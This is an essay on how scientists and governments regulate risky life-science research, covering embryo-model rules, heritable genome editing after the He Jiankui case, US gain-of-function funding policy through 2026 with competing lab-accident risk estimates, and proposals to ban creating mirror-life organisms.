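Rules on embryo models have become stricter. Under the 2021 guidelines, only "integrated" models, broadly those that imitate the whole embryo, needed full specialised review. In August 2025 the ISSCR dropped the distinction and put all three-dimensional models under specialised oversight, according to BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*. The level of scrutiny depends on the model's complexity. Every project needs a scientific rationale and a time limit tied to the stage of development being studied, and reviewers may never approve an open-ended project.

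The same update widened the prohibited category. The ISSCR already barred scientists from putting a human embryo model into a uterus. It now also bars them from growing one in an artificial system designed to bring it to viability, a process it calls ectogenesis. The ban covers reproductive, scientific and commercial purposes.

Nobody can yet do what the ISSCR has prohibited, just as nobody could break the 14-day rule in 1984. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun said at an event in 2026 that no laboratory-grown model could develop into a human being, according to the Harvard Gazette's *You’re getting a divorce. What happens to the frozen embryo?* (2026). But some scientists already have a reason to move in that direction. The journalist Antonio Regalado said at the same event that the researcher Jacob Hanna intends to grow embryo models to harvest useful human tissues, and that very rich people who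 hope to live much longer are taking an interest in the field.

The new limit will probably be harder to enforce than the old one. An inspector can check how many days an embryo has spent in culture, but judging whether a model is "designed to develop to viability" requires knowing its purpose and forecasting what it could become. A team growing older and older models for their tissue could truthfully say that it never intended them to reach viability. The time limit that reviewers set for each project may therefore restrict research more than the prohibition does.

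### The gene-edited children of 2018

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced at an international summit on genome editing that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2025). He used CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place. In embryos, it can cause large unintended changes and sometimes the loss of a whole chromosome, according to Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026).

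The profession's position was already fairly clear in 2017, when the US science academies said that heritable editing was not ready and that doctors should one day consider it only for serious diseases and disabilities (KEDT, *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK*, 2017). He Jiankui's experiment met neither condition, since the method was unsafe and the girls had no disease to correct.

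Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, but only after the gene-edited girls had been born. Colleagues, employers and journals can't enforce a code against an experiment they don't know about. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made it a specific crime to implant a gene-edited embryo.

This is only one case, and it does not show how many other scientists the professional norm has held back. Everyone observed the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974, which had no legal force either. But a norm that nearly everyone follows is not enough for heritable editing, because a single scientist who breaks it can create a child who has to live with the result.

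The code may have even less influence over private companies. Origin Genomics in New York edits cells from donated embryos and hopes to show that the method could be safe for making babies, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). At least one other American company, Preventive, does similar work. Investors can fund this research, and it doesn't depend on academic careers or journals' approval. Congress has long blocked pregnancies from edited embryos by barring the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments. Cathy Tie, who runs Origin, hopes that enough safety data will persuade Congress to lift the ban.

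National laws also have gaps, since some countries have no clear rule on heritable editing. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) counted 75 countries that prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly permitted it. R. Alta Charo, a lawyer who co-chaired the US academies' committee, worries that patients will travel to clinics in places with looser regulation.

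### Calls for a moratorium on heritable editing

Writing in *Nature* in 2019, several leading scientists called for a global moratorium. They wanted countries to agree not to approve pregnancies with edited embryos unless certain conditions were met, but other scientists disagreed, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*. In 2023 the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* concluded that the conditions for heritable editing had still not been met.

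In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year halt to heritable human genome editing. They argued that the technique was unsafe, that there was no compelling medical need for it and that the world lacked the necessary regulation and ethical consensus (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They also wanted stronger national laws and proposed denying money, academic rewards, equipment and materials to anyone who went ahead. The call has no legal force, but the measures it proposes would affect some people whom a professional code alone does not.

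The three organisations repeated the call in November 2025, after news reports about the new companies. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they asked for safety data from several generations of non-human primates and said that ethical concerns would remain even with such data. Monkeys take years to mature, so a study that began in 2025 might cover only two or three generations by 2035. The conditions therefore seem hard to meet within ten years, and the halt could easily run past its end date.

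The technique has improved since then. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, in early human embryos. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that the team found no chromosomal damage but still called clinical use premature. A Cambridge team led by Kathy Niakan published related work that month. Both teams found that some embryos carried the edit in only some of their cells, and both found some unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA.

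The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler responded with another call for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026). In August, Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) argued against any use for at least ten years, for much the same reasons as the 2025 declaration.

Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics at the University of Chicago, identified a deeper problem with the safety condition, which is that nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child. Embryo and animal studies can reduce the uncertainty, but the final evidence can come only from the act that the moratorium forbids. Unless someone eventually decides that incomplete evidence is good enough, the moratorium will in practice become a permanent ban.

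Others want to reopen the question now. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that methods for reversing an edit undermine the traditional prohibition on heritable editing, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). Reversal would probably help later generations more than the first child, who would already have developed with the edited DNA. South Africa's national research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines but withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. A national meeting in October 2026 began a wider consultation on whether to allow heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

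## Gain-of-function research: from case-by-case review to a funding ban

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin. The dispute concerns experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, for example by helping a virus spread between people. The United States pays for a large share of the world's research on infectious disease, and since 2012 its government has controlled these experiments mainly by deciding which ones to fund. For most of that time reviewers judged risky projects one by one, but in July 2026 the government added a prohibited tier.

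### The H5N1 ferret studies

In the early 2000s the H5N1 bird flu virus killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The virologists Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, independently tried to find out whether that could change. Both produced viruses that could spread between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

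Both teams hoped to identify genetic changes that health authorities could look for in the wild. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in some natural strain, though no single strain had them all. The wild virus might therefore have already been evolving toward spreading among people.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the US government, was more worried that someone could use the details to make a weapon, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. It recommended against publication but changed its mind in 2012 after the teams revised their papers, and *Nature* and *Science* published them.

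By then the viruses already existed. Withholding a paper may prevent misuse, but it does not prevent laboratory accidents, and the decision comes after the public has paid for the work. Most of the later American rules therefore apply before a grant is made.

Flu researchers also announced a voluntary pause in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days while people discussed the work, but did not resume until January 2013, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Like the 1974 halt, the pause depended on goodwill, but this time the researchers already had the organisms that people were worried about.

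### American policy from 2012 to 2026

The US government has made four major changes to its approach since its first policy in 2012. The table leaves out some smaller revisions.

| Year | Measure | Work covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | First policy on "dual use research of concern" | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins | Federal agencies review projects and reduce the risks |
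| 2014 | Funding pause | Experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread in mammals by the respiratory route | No new federal money |
| 2017 | Review framework | Enhanced versions of pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Extra review by the health department, then possible funding |
| 2024 | Combined policy | Listed agents in Category 1, pandemic pathogens in Category 2 | Review, with more of it for Category 2 |
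| 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Any biological agent, if the consequences could be serious enough | No federal money for the most dangerous work, outside review for doubtful cases |

"Dual use" research can help people but could also give someone the means to do serious harm with little further work. Within two years, it was obvious that the first list left out important viruses. When the government extended the policy to universities in September 2014, the Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) pointed out that the 15 listed agents did not include SARS and MERS, two of the most worrying new viruses. Three weeks later, the White House stopped funding some experiments with those viruses.

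The 2014 pause was both a funding ban and a moratorium, meant to last until the government had a new policy for gain-of-function research. That took more than three years. When the NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, it added a review step for grants that proposed making viruses more dangerous (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). The new review framework had a narrow scope, and only a handful of projects ever went through the extra review.

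### Categories 1 and 2 in the 2024 policy

The policy of May 2024 sorted work by combining the agent with the result that scientists could reasonably anticipate. A project belonged in Category 1 if it met three conditions:

- It used a listed agent or toxin. The list was much longer than the original 15 and included every pathogen in the highest risk group.
- Experts could reasonably anticipate at least one of nine results, such as easier spread, greater virulence, resistance to treatment or a wider range of hosts.
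- Someone could misuse the result, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security.

Category 2 covered pathogens that could cause a human pandemic, including any that the experiment might create. Its list of anticipated results was shorter: easier spread among people, greater virulence in people, better evasion of human immunity, or the use or reconstruction of an extinct or already enhanced pathogen. The result also had to be one that might significantly threaten public health or national security. A project that met the definitions of both categories went into Category 2.

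An experiment expected to help a listed cattle virus spread between herds would have been Category 1 if the virus posed no pandemic threat to people. A similar experiment on a flu virus that might then spread among people would have been Category 2. For Category 1, the institution and the funding agency reviewed the project and agreed on a plan to reduce its risks. Category 2 projects also needed a review by the agency's parent department. The government could still fund work in either category after review, so the scheme had no prohibited tier.

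The policy recommended that institutions receiving federal life-science funding apply similar oversight to their privately funded projects, but it did not directly regulate private research, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Supporters of tighter rules called it the clearest set of rules in the world for this kind of science. They also wanted Congress to extend it to all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, regardless of who funded it, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

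The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The White House missed the deadline by more than ten months. While the replacement was overdue, Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

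### The definition of dangerous gain-of-function research

The United States Government (2026) dated its new policy 20 July and released it on 28 July. The policy's stated premise is that some life-science research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

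1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which expressly includes creating mirror organisms (a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules);
2. disrupting a useful immune response or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or other interventions, or helping it escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
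6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

The second condition has to exclude a lot of research, because the list by itself covers plenty of ordinary biology. For instance, a team might adapt a human virus to mice to test drugs on them. That changes the virus's host range but may not make it more dangerous to anyone. The policy's examples of serious consequences are much larger harms, such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or trade losses in an important farm commodity. They also include harm from the information a study produces.

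The policy separately classifies work that *could potentially* lead to one of the same outcomes, with the same kind of consequences, as potential dangerous gain-of-function research. An outcome counts if relevant experts would generally expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would consider it technically possible but highly unlikely. The 2024 policy used nearly the same wording for a result that was "reasonably anticipated". The prohibited class begins at a "substantial risk", which the policy does not define. A reviewer therefore has to distinguish a substantial risk from a merely non-trivial one to decide whether a project is ineligible or can still get a grant.

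A footnote makes the boundary even less certain. Some of this research helps develop vaccines and treatments, and under the footnote people must weigh that benefit against the possible harm. If reviewers can count benefits when they decide whether a project meets the definition, they are still making some judgments case by case, even though the ban looks like a strictly prohibited tier because nobody can waive it.

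### Research abroad

The first of the two rules on foreign research prohibits federal funding for research in a "country of concern", and for research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. Officials publish the lists. The ban depends on where the research takes place and who does it, not on how dangerous the experiment is. Since the policy defines life-science research to include practically all of biology, federal money could not pay for a harmless study of butterflies in a listed country.

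The second part covers research in other countries that could reasonably threaten health, safety, the economy or national security. This research can receive federal money after the funding agency has assessed the threat and checked that the foreign institution can meet American oversight standards.

### Attestation, outside review and penalties

A scientist who applies for a federal grant has to classify the project before anyone else does.

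1. The lead scientist decides whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and attests to the answer in writing. The institution then certifies the application.
2. If the project may meet either definition, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write a first analysis of its risks and benefits.
3. If the funding agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. It cannot be a plan for doing such research safely.
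4. A single outside review board, which serves all the federal agencies, examines the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The funding agency then decides.

The board may also audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year. Its members' names are public, and it must publish an annual report on its recommendations.

Agency heads can request a faster review, usually within 30 days, for research whose potential benefits exceed its risks and that is either necessary in a declared health or agricultural emergency or critical to national security. This review appears to be part of the same system, and the policy does not authorise the board to approve work that meets the prohibited definition. In an emergency, however, officials would presumably face pressure to read the definition narrowly.

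After funding begins, scientists must keep checking whether their project meets the prohibited definition. If it does, they must stop at once and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose current grants and up to five years of eligibility for new ones. These penalties can apply even for failing to recognise an unexpected result. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* also warns of possible liability under the False Claims Act, which prohibits obtaining federal money by false statements.

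### What remains legal

The 2026 policy is only a funding ban, so privately funded experiments stay legal unless another law forbids them. Older legal controls on particularly dangerous pathogens and toxins remain in force. According to the policy, Congress would have to pass a law to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations. An interagency group is to look at options.

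The ban still has some influence on privately funded research. An institution with federal life-science grants must check all its research and report each year to its main funding agency any privately funded project classed as dangerous or potentially dangerous. Institutions with no federal funding are only encouraged to set up similar controls, but not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. These rules could be nearly as effective as a law for a large university, which can hardly do without federal grants, but a private company that never applies for them has much less to lose.

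Purely computational research also remains eligible for federal funding, even if it designs a new agent, unless an entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a White House group will monitor the combination of AI and biology, but that there is no outright ban on using AI for hazardous projects.

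The projects suspended under the 2025 order did not restart when the policy came out, and the NIH will keep them paused until the implementation rules and the review board exist, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). There were 40 such projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news story. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so scientists do not usually consider it likely to cause a dangerous new epidemic. Some of the other paused projects studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly.

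### Lists of agents and tests based on consequences

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The 2017 and 2024 rules had already made part of this shift. The 2026 policy completes it by defining biological agents to include practically any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food or materials.

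A list of organisms is easy to apply and inspect. But officials must first add an organism to it, which is difficult if the organism is new to science or the experiment will create it. A list can also miss dangerous changes in an organism. An unlisted virus that has just become able to spread through the air may be a greater threat than a listed one that hasn't changed. The omission of SARS and MERS in 2014 is fairly strong evidence that officials cannot be relied on to keep a list up to date.

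A test based on consequences covers all these cases, but someone has to predict the result. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, objects that researchers can't always do this, and that they do the experiment because they don't know the result. Her objection is strongest where the definition covers a "substantial risk" of an outcome that nobody is aiming for. If a team *seeks* to make a virus more transmissible, its proposal shows that. Reviewers could have seen what the scientists in the ferret studies were trying to do without forecasting the outcome. If a team *achieves* a dangerous result, nobody has to predict it, but reviewers learn of it only after the experiment.

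Even with a clear aim, reviewers must predict the effect on society. They have to consider whether the organism could escape, whether it would spread outside the lab, and how well medicine could control it. The scientist applying for the grant gives the first answer. That scientist usually knows the work best but has an interest in giving a reassuring answer, although the penalties discourage understating the risk.

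Combining the two tests would probably work better than using either alone. A list could give a quick answer for familiar agents and experiments, and a test based on consequences could cover the rest. The 2024 policy roughly combined the two, though it was never adequately tested in practice. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) instead proposes keeping the new definition and having agencies adopt objective criteria for applying it.

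### Two estimates of the risk

Predictions differ widely in the field's longest-running quantitative dispute. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated how many deaths to expect from a year's work in one laboratory that creates new potential pandemic pathogens. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they argued for a moratorium on only this kind of work and wrote that scientists can do almost all research on dangerous pathogens with little or no risk of starting an epidemic.

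The calculation multiplies three numbers:

*expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that the infection starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic*

They based the first number on the record of American biosafety level 3 laboratories, which implied about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year. They took the second, 5% to 60%, from earlier studies. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% a year that one laboratory starts a pandemic. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The higher figure assumes that a third of 7 billion people catch a virus that kills 60% of those infected.

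*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes their published result as 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The lower figure combines the smallest death toll with the higher probability. Using the lowest value for both would give 200. That tenfold difference looks small compared with the gap between their result and Fouchier's reply.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, argued that the average laboratory was the wrong comparison for the one in Rotterdam. Only experienced, extensively trained people could enter the Rotterdam facility, and they handled animals in pairs. They worked with closed cabinets and isolators, wore protective equipment and had all received a vaccine that matched the virus. Fouchier started from the same data, adjusted for these precautions, and concluded that the laboratory would start a pandemic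 once in 33 billion years.

In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) identified the first source of the gap. Fouchier put the chance of an infection at one in 10 million per worker per year, or one in a million per year for a laboratory with ten workers. The table compares the inputs, with Fouchier's figure for the second step inferred from his other two.

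| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infection in a laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000 times |
| Infection starts a pandemic | 5% to 60% | About 1 in 33,000 | About 1,700 to 20,000 times |
| Pandemic in a laboratory-year | About 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33 billion | About 3 million to 33 million times |

This gap comes entirely from the difference in probability. If the range of deaths is kept the same, Fouchier's probability gives about 0.00006 to 0.04 expected deaths per laboratory-year, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby's gives at least hundreds a year on average.

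The first disagreement is about how much the precautions reduce the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets”*, suggested counting infections per hour of work. One group of US government laboratories had three known infections in 634,500 hours at level 3, or about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year (roughly 2,000 hours). Lipsitch and Inglesby also noted that even if a laboratory has had no infections, the true yearly rate could be as high as three divided by the number of years observed. By that rule, supporting Fouchier's figure from experience alone would take about 3 million laboratory-years without an infection.

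Fouchier answered that Klotz had not shown how to adjust the numbers for the precautions in place. Dutch and US inspectors had audited the facility, and Fouchier added that many of the critics' arguments applied equally to research on natural pathogens. It is fair to object that an average includes laboratories with weaker safeguards, but a two-thousandfold improvement needs strong evidence. Separate precautions multiply each other's benefits only if they fail independently, and one tired or careless person can defeat several at once. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) objects that most of Fouchier's discussion concerned mechanical systems, although human error caused a high percentage of incidents.

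The second disagreement, over the chance that an infection in the community goes global, has received less attention but matters at least as much. Klotz cites two other studies that put this chance at 5% to 15% and 1% to 30%. Vaccinated workers might be less likely to pass the virus on, which could explain some of the gap between these estimates and 1 in 33,000, but probably not all of it.

An independent assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was much closer to the critics' estimates. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the chance of an accident in this research causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. That figure covers all US laboratories together, so the risk for each would be lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby thought, but still far higher than one in 33 billion.

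The risk also adds up across laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that in 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would together have about a 1% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic over ten years.

Fouchier's estimate is not credible as a statement of current knowledge, because no record of safe operation could come close to supporting it. The Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate has better evidence behind it for an average laboratory, but weaker evidence for an unusually careful one. A review board deciding whether a "substantial risk" exists will also have to choose between relying on the general record of laboratories and relying on the precautions of the one under review, usually with less data than flu researchers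 have.

### Reactions to the 2026 policy

The policy's critics include people who wanted tighter rules. Lipsitch, who had cautiously supported the 2025 order, told Reardon (2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*) that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought the government intended to discourage all infectious disease research.

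The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) supports strong oversight but objects to the broad definitions and the unclear line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work. ASM (2026) warned that the resulting ban would weaken the country's preparation for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran questioned what gap another oversight committee would fill.

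In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes almost all of the policy. Wain-Hobson approves of making lead scientists responsible, since they can anticipate their results better than a government official can, and of outside review for doubtful cases, since no list can cover everything biologists might do. Wain-Hobson dismisses the complaint about breadth on the ground that most of the seven outcomes come from a well-known 2004 report by the US National Academies, the Fink report. But that report proposed that experts review such experiments before anyone did them, and a list suitable for deciding what to review may be much too broad for deciding what to refuse.

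The two sides also disagree about whether the prohibited research has ever been useful. In the *Baltimore Sun* in August 2026, W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued that gain-of-function research is essential for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, replied that they had confused the dangerous kind with the rest, and challenged them to name one case in which the dangerous kind had helped to develop a test, drug or vaccine. But Wain-Hobson thinks it would be a dereliction of duty not to study natural viruses. When the Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, for example, scientists already knew that it passes between people only with difficulty.

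That is a reasonable challenge to anyone who defends experiments like the ferret studies. It is less helpful for judging the policy, because the suspension also stopped tuberculosis and antibody projects that neither side had been arguing about. If the final rules let those projects resume quickly, the complaint about a chilling effect on research will be much weaker.

Others think the ban covers too little research. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, said the outside board would stop funding agencies from judging their own work. The molecular biologist Alina Chan went further in an August 2026 essay in the *New York Times*, calling for binding rules from a regulator independent of both scientists and their funders. According to The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, Chan was especially worried about privately financed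 and foreign research. Fouchier's laboratory, for example, is in Rotterdam, so the American government can refuse to fund its experiments but cannot forbid them.

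## Mirror life: a ban proposed before the work is possible

The American funding ban of July 2026 covers mirror organisms, which nobody has ever made. A mirror organism would be a living thing whose molecules are mirror images of those in known life. Most estimates put the ability to create one at least ten years away. In 2024 a group that included some of the scientists best placed to create one asked for a ban on doing so. Few people now defend making a mirror organism, but people disagree about how much of the research leading up to it should also stop.

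### Molecules and their mirror images

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left hand and a right hand. Both forms contain the same atoms in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. Living things use almost only one form of each molecule, with left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA and RNA. This matters because molecules in the body work by fitting together. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but their bodies can't use it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

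Chemists already make mirror-image proteins and stretches of mirror DNA. The body breaks these down slowly and its immune system often ignores them, so they could become longer-lasting drugs. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes such molecules as "not a focus of concern", though perhaps not free of risk. The worry is about mirror life, which could reproduce. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so a mirror organism could only come from a laboratory.

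### The warning of December 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria or any other mirror organism. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and specialists in immunology, ecology, plant biology and biosecurity. Many of them also wrote a 299-page technical report that sets out the evidence.

Some of the authors had worked towards mirror cells themselves. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (2024) reports that recipients of that money signed the warning. Two of the signatories, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create mirror life. Scientists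 rarely ask for a ban on their own long-term goal, so their change of mind deserves some weight, although it is not evidence about how the bacteria would behave.

The immune system recognises microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist being cut up, a step immune cells normally rely on to inspect a protein, and that they don't reliably trigger antibodies, so a mirror bacterium might go largely undetected. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and immune defences clear them. If those defences failed, even a bacterium with no special ability to cause disease might multiply until it killed its host. Adamala and colleagues think the same could happen in a great many animals and plants.

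They expected natural predators to fail for a similar reason. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror cell, many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest one, and most natural antibiotics would probably not work on it. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and keep exposing people, crops and wildlife to infection. Doctors might eventually be able to treat patients with mirror antibiotics, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems that way.

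"Confronting risks of mirror life" acknowledges how little of this anyone has tested. It says that its authors "cannot rule out" deadly infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, and that most of them were sceptical at first. According to Asimov Press, the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. Kay said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

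Adamala and colleagues recommended a ban anyway because the harm could be irreversible and they saw little to gain. Mirror bacteria might be used to make mirror drugs or develop cell therapies, but chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. They asked governments not to permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making two of the main components, a complete mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some mirror-image building blocks. They wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for other purposes, or on most research into synthetic cells.

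The proposed ban has no exception for research with good safeguards, so it would create a prohibited tier. Like a moratorium, it could also be lifted, since the authors would reconsider if "compelling evidence" showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. They did not say who should judge that evidence.

### Why the usual tiers don't fit

A biosafety committee would have no record of a mirror organism to go by, and judging it by its relatives would be misleading. The closest relative of a mirror copy of harmless *E. coli* is the ordinary version, which belongs at level 1, but the concern is that the defences that keep the ordinary version harmless would not work against a copy with reversed molecules.

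Even level 4 might not be enough. If ten laboratories worked with mirror bacteria for 20 years and had the same infection rate as American level 3 laboratories, about one per 500 laboratory-years, the chance of at least one infection would be about 33%. Level 4 laboratories might do much better, and one infected worker would not necessarily start an outbreak. But even a far lower rate would be hard to accept if a single escape could be irreversible.

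Researchers could also design the bacteria to depend on a substance not found in nature, much as the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA relied on crippled bacteria. Adamala and colleagues answer that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that someone else could remove it on purpose or repeat the work without it. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, one of Adamala's co-authors, imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror life is "completely safe" because the company will keep it contained. Even if the company kept its promise, it would have shown others that mirror life can be made.

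Scientists can reduce uncertainty about most germs by studying them in a secure laboratory. But they can't test how a mirror bacterium would fare in soil or in a living animal without first making one and so creating the hazard, just as they can't fully test heritable genome editing without a pregnancy.

Scientists can still test parts of the argument safely. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, has drawn up a list of experiments that need no mirror organism and would not bring one closer. Its first computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The evidence on immunity is weaker, partly because the sugars that help immune systems recognise microbes already vary in handedness between species. If animals turned out to respond strongly to mirror components, the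 case for a ban would be much weaker, though the ecological worry would remain.

### Objections to the alarm

Some biologists doubt that a mirror bacterium would spread far. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks it would be at a severe competitive disadvantage, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it, and its competitors have had billions of years to adapt.

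James Smith, a co-author, replied in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2025) that a mirror bacterium need only be able to grow to do harm. It would not have to outcompete natural bacteria inside a host that could not fight it off. Adamala and colleagues add that some nutrients have no handedness and that freedom from predators might make up for a poorer diet. This is a good answer about infection, because the tissues at risk normally contain almost no competing bacteria. It is less convincing about soil and seawater, where nobody knows whether the lack of predators would outweigh the lack of food.

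British government science advisers have raised a related doubt, according to kz24.news. The reversed structure that might hide a bacterium from the immune system could also disrupt some of the mechanisms bacteria use to infect cells. The authors would presumably reply that a bacterium needs no special tools if the body does not resist it. The most important thing to test is therefore the strength of the immune response.

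Others object to the timing. Chemistry World reports that Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, supports caution but doubts that a mirror bacterium is foreseeable. Researchers quoted in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025) expect building one to take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. George Church, the Harvard geneticist and a signatory of the warning, however, told *Harvard Magazine* that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already build on the published work. The October 2026 Straits Times article reports that progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing mirror life closer, so the older estimates may be too long.

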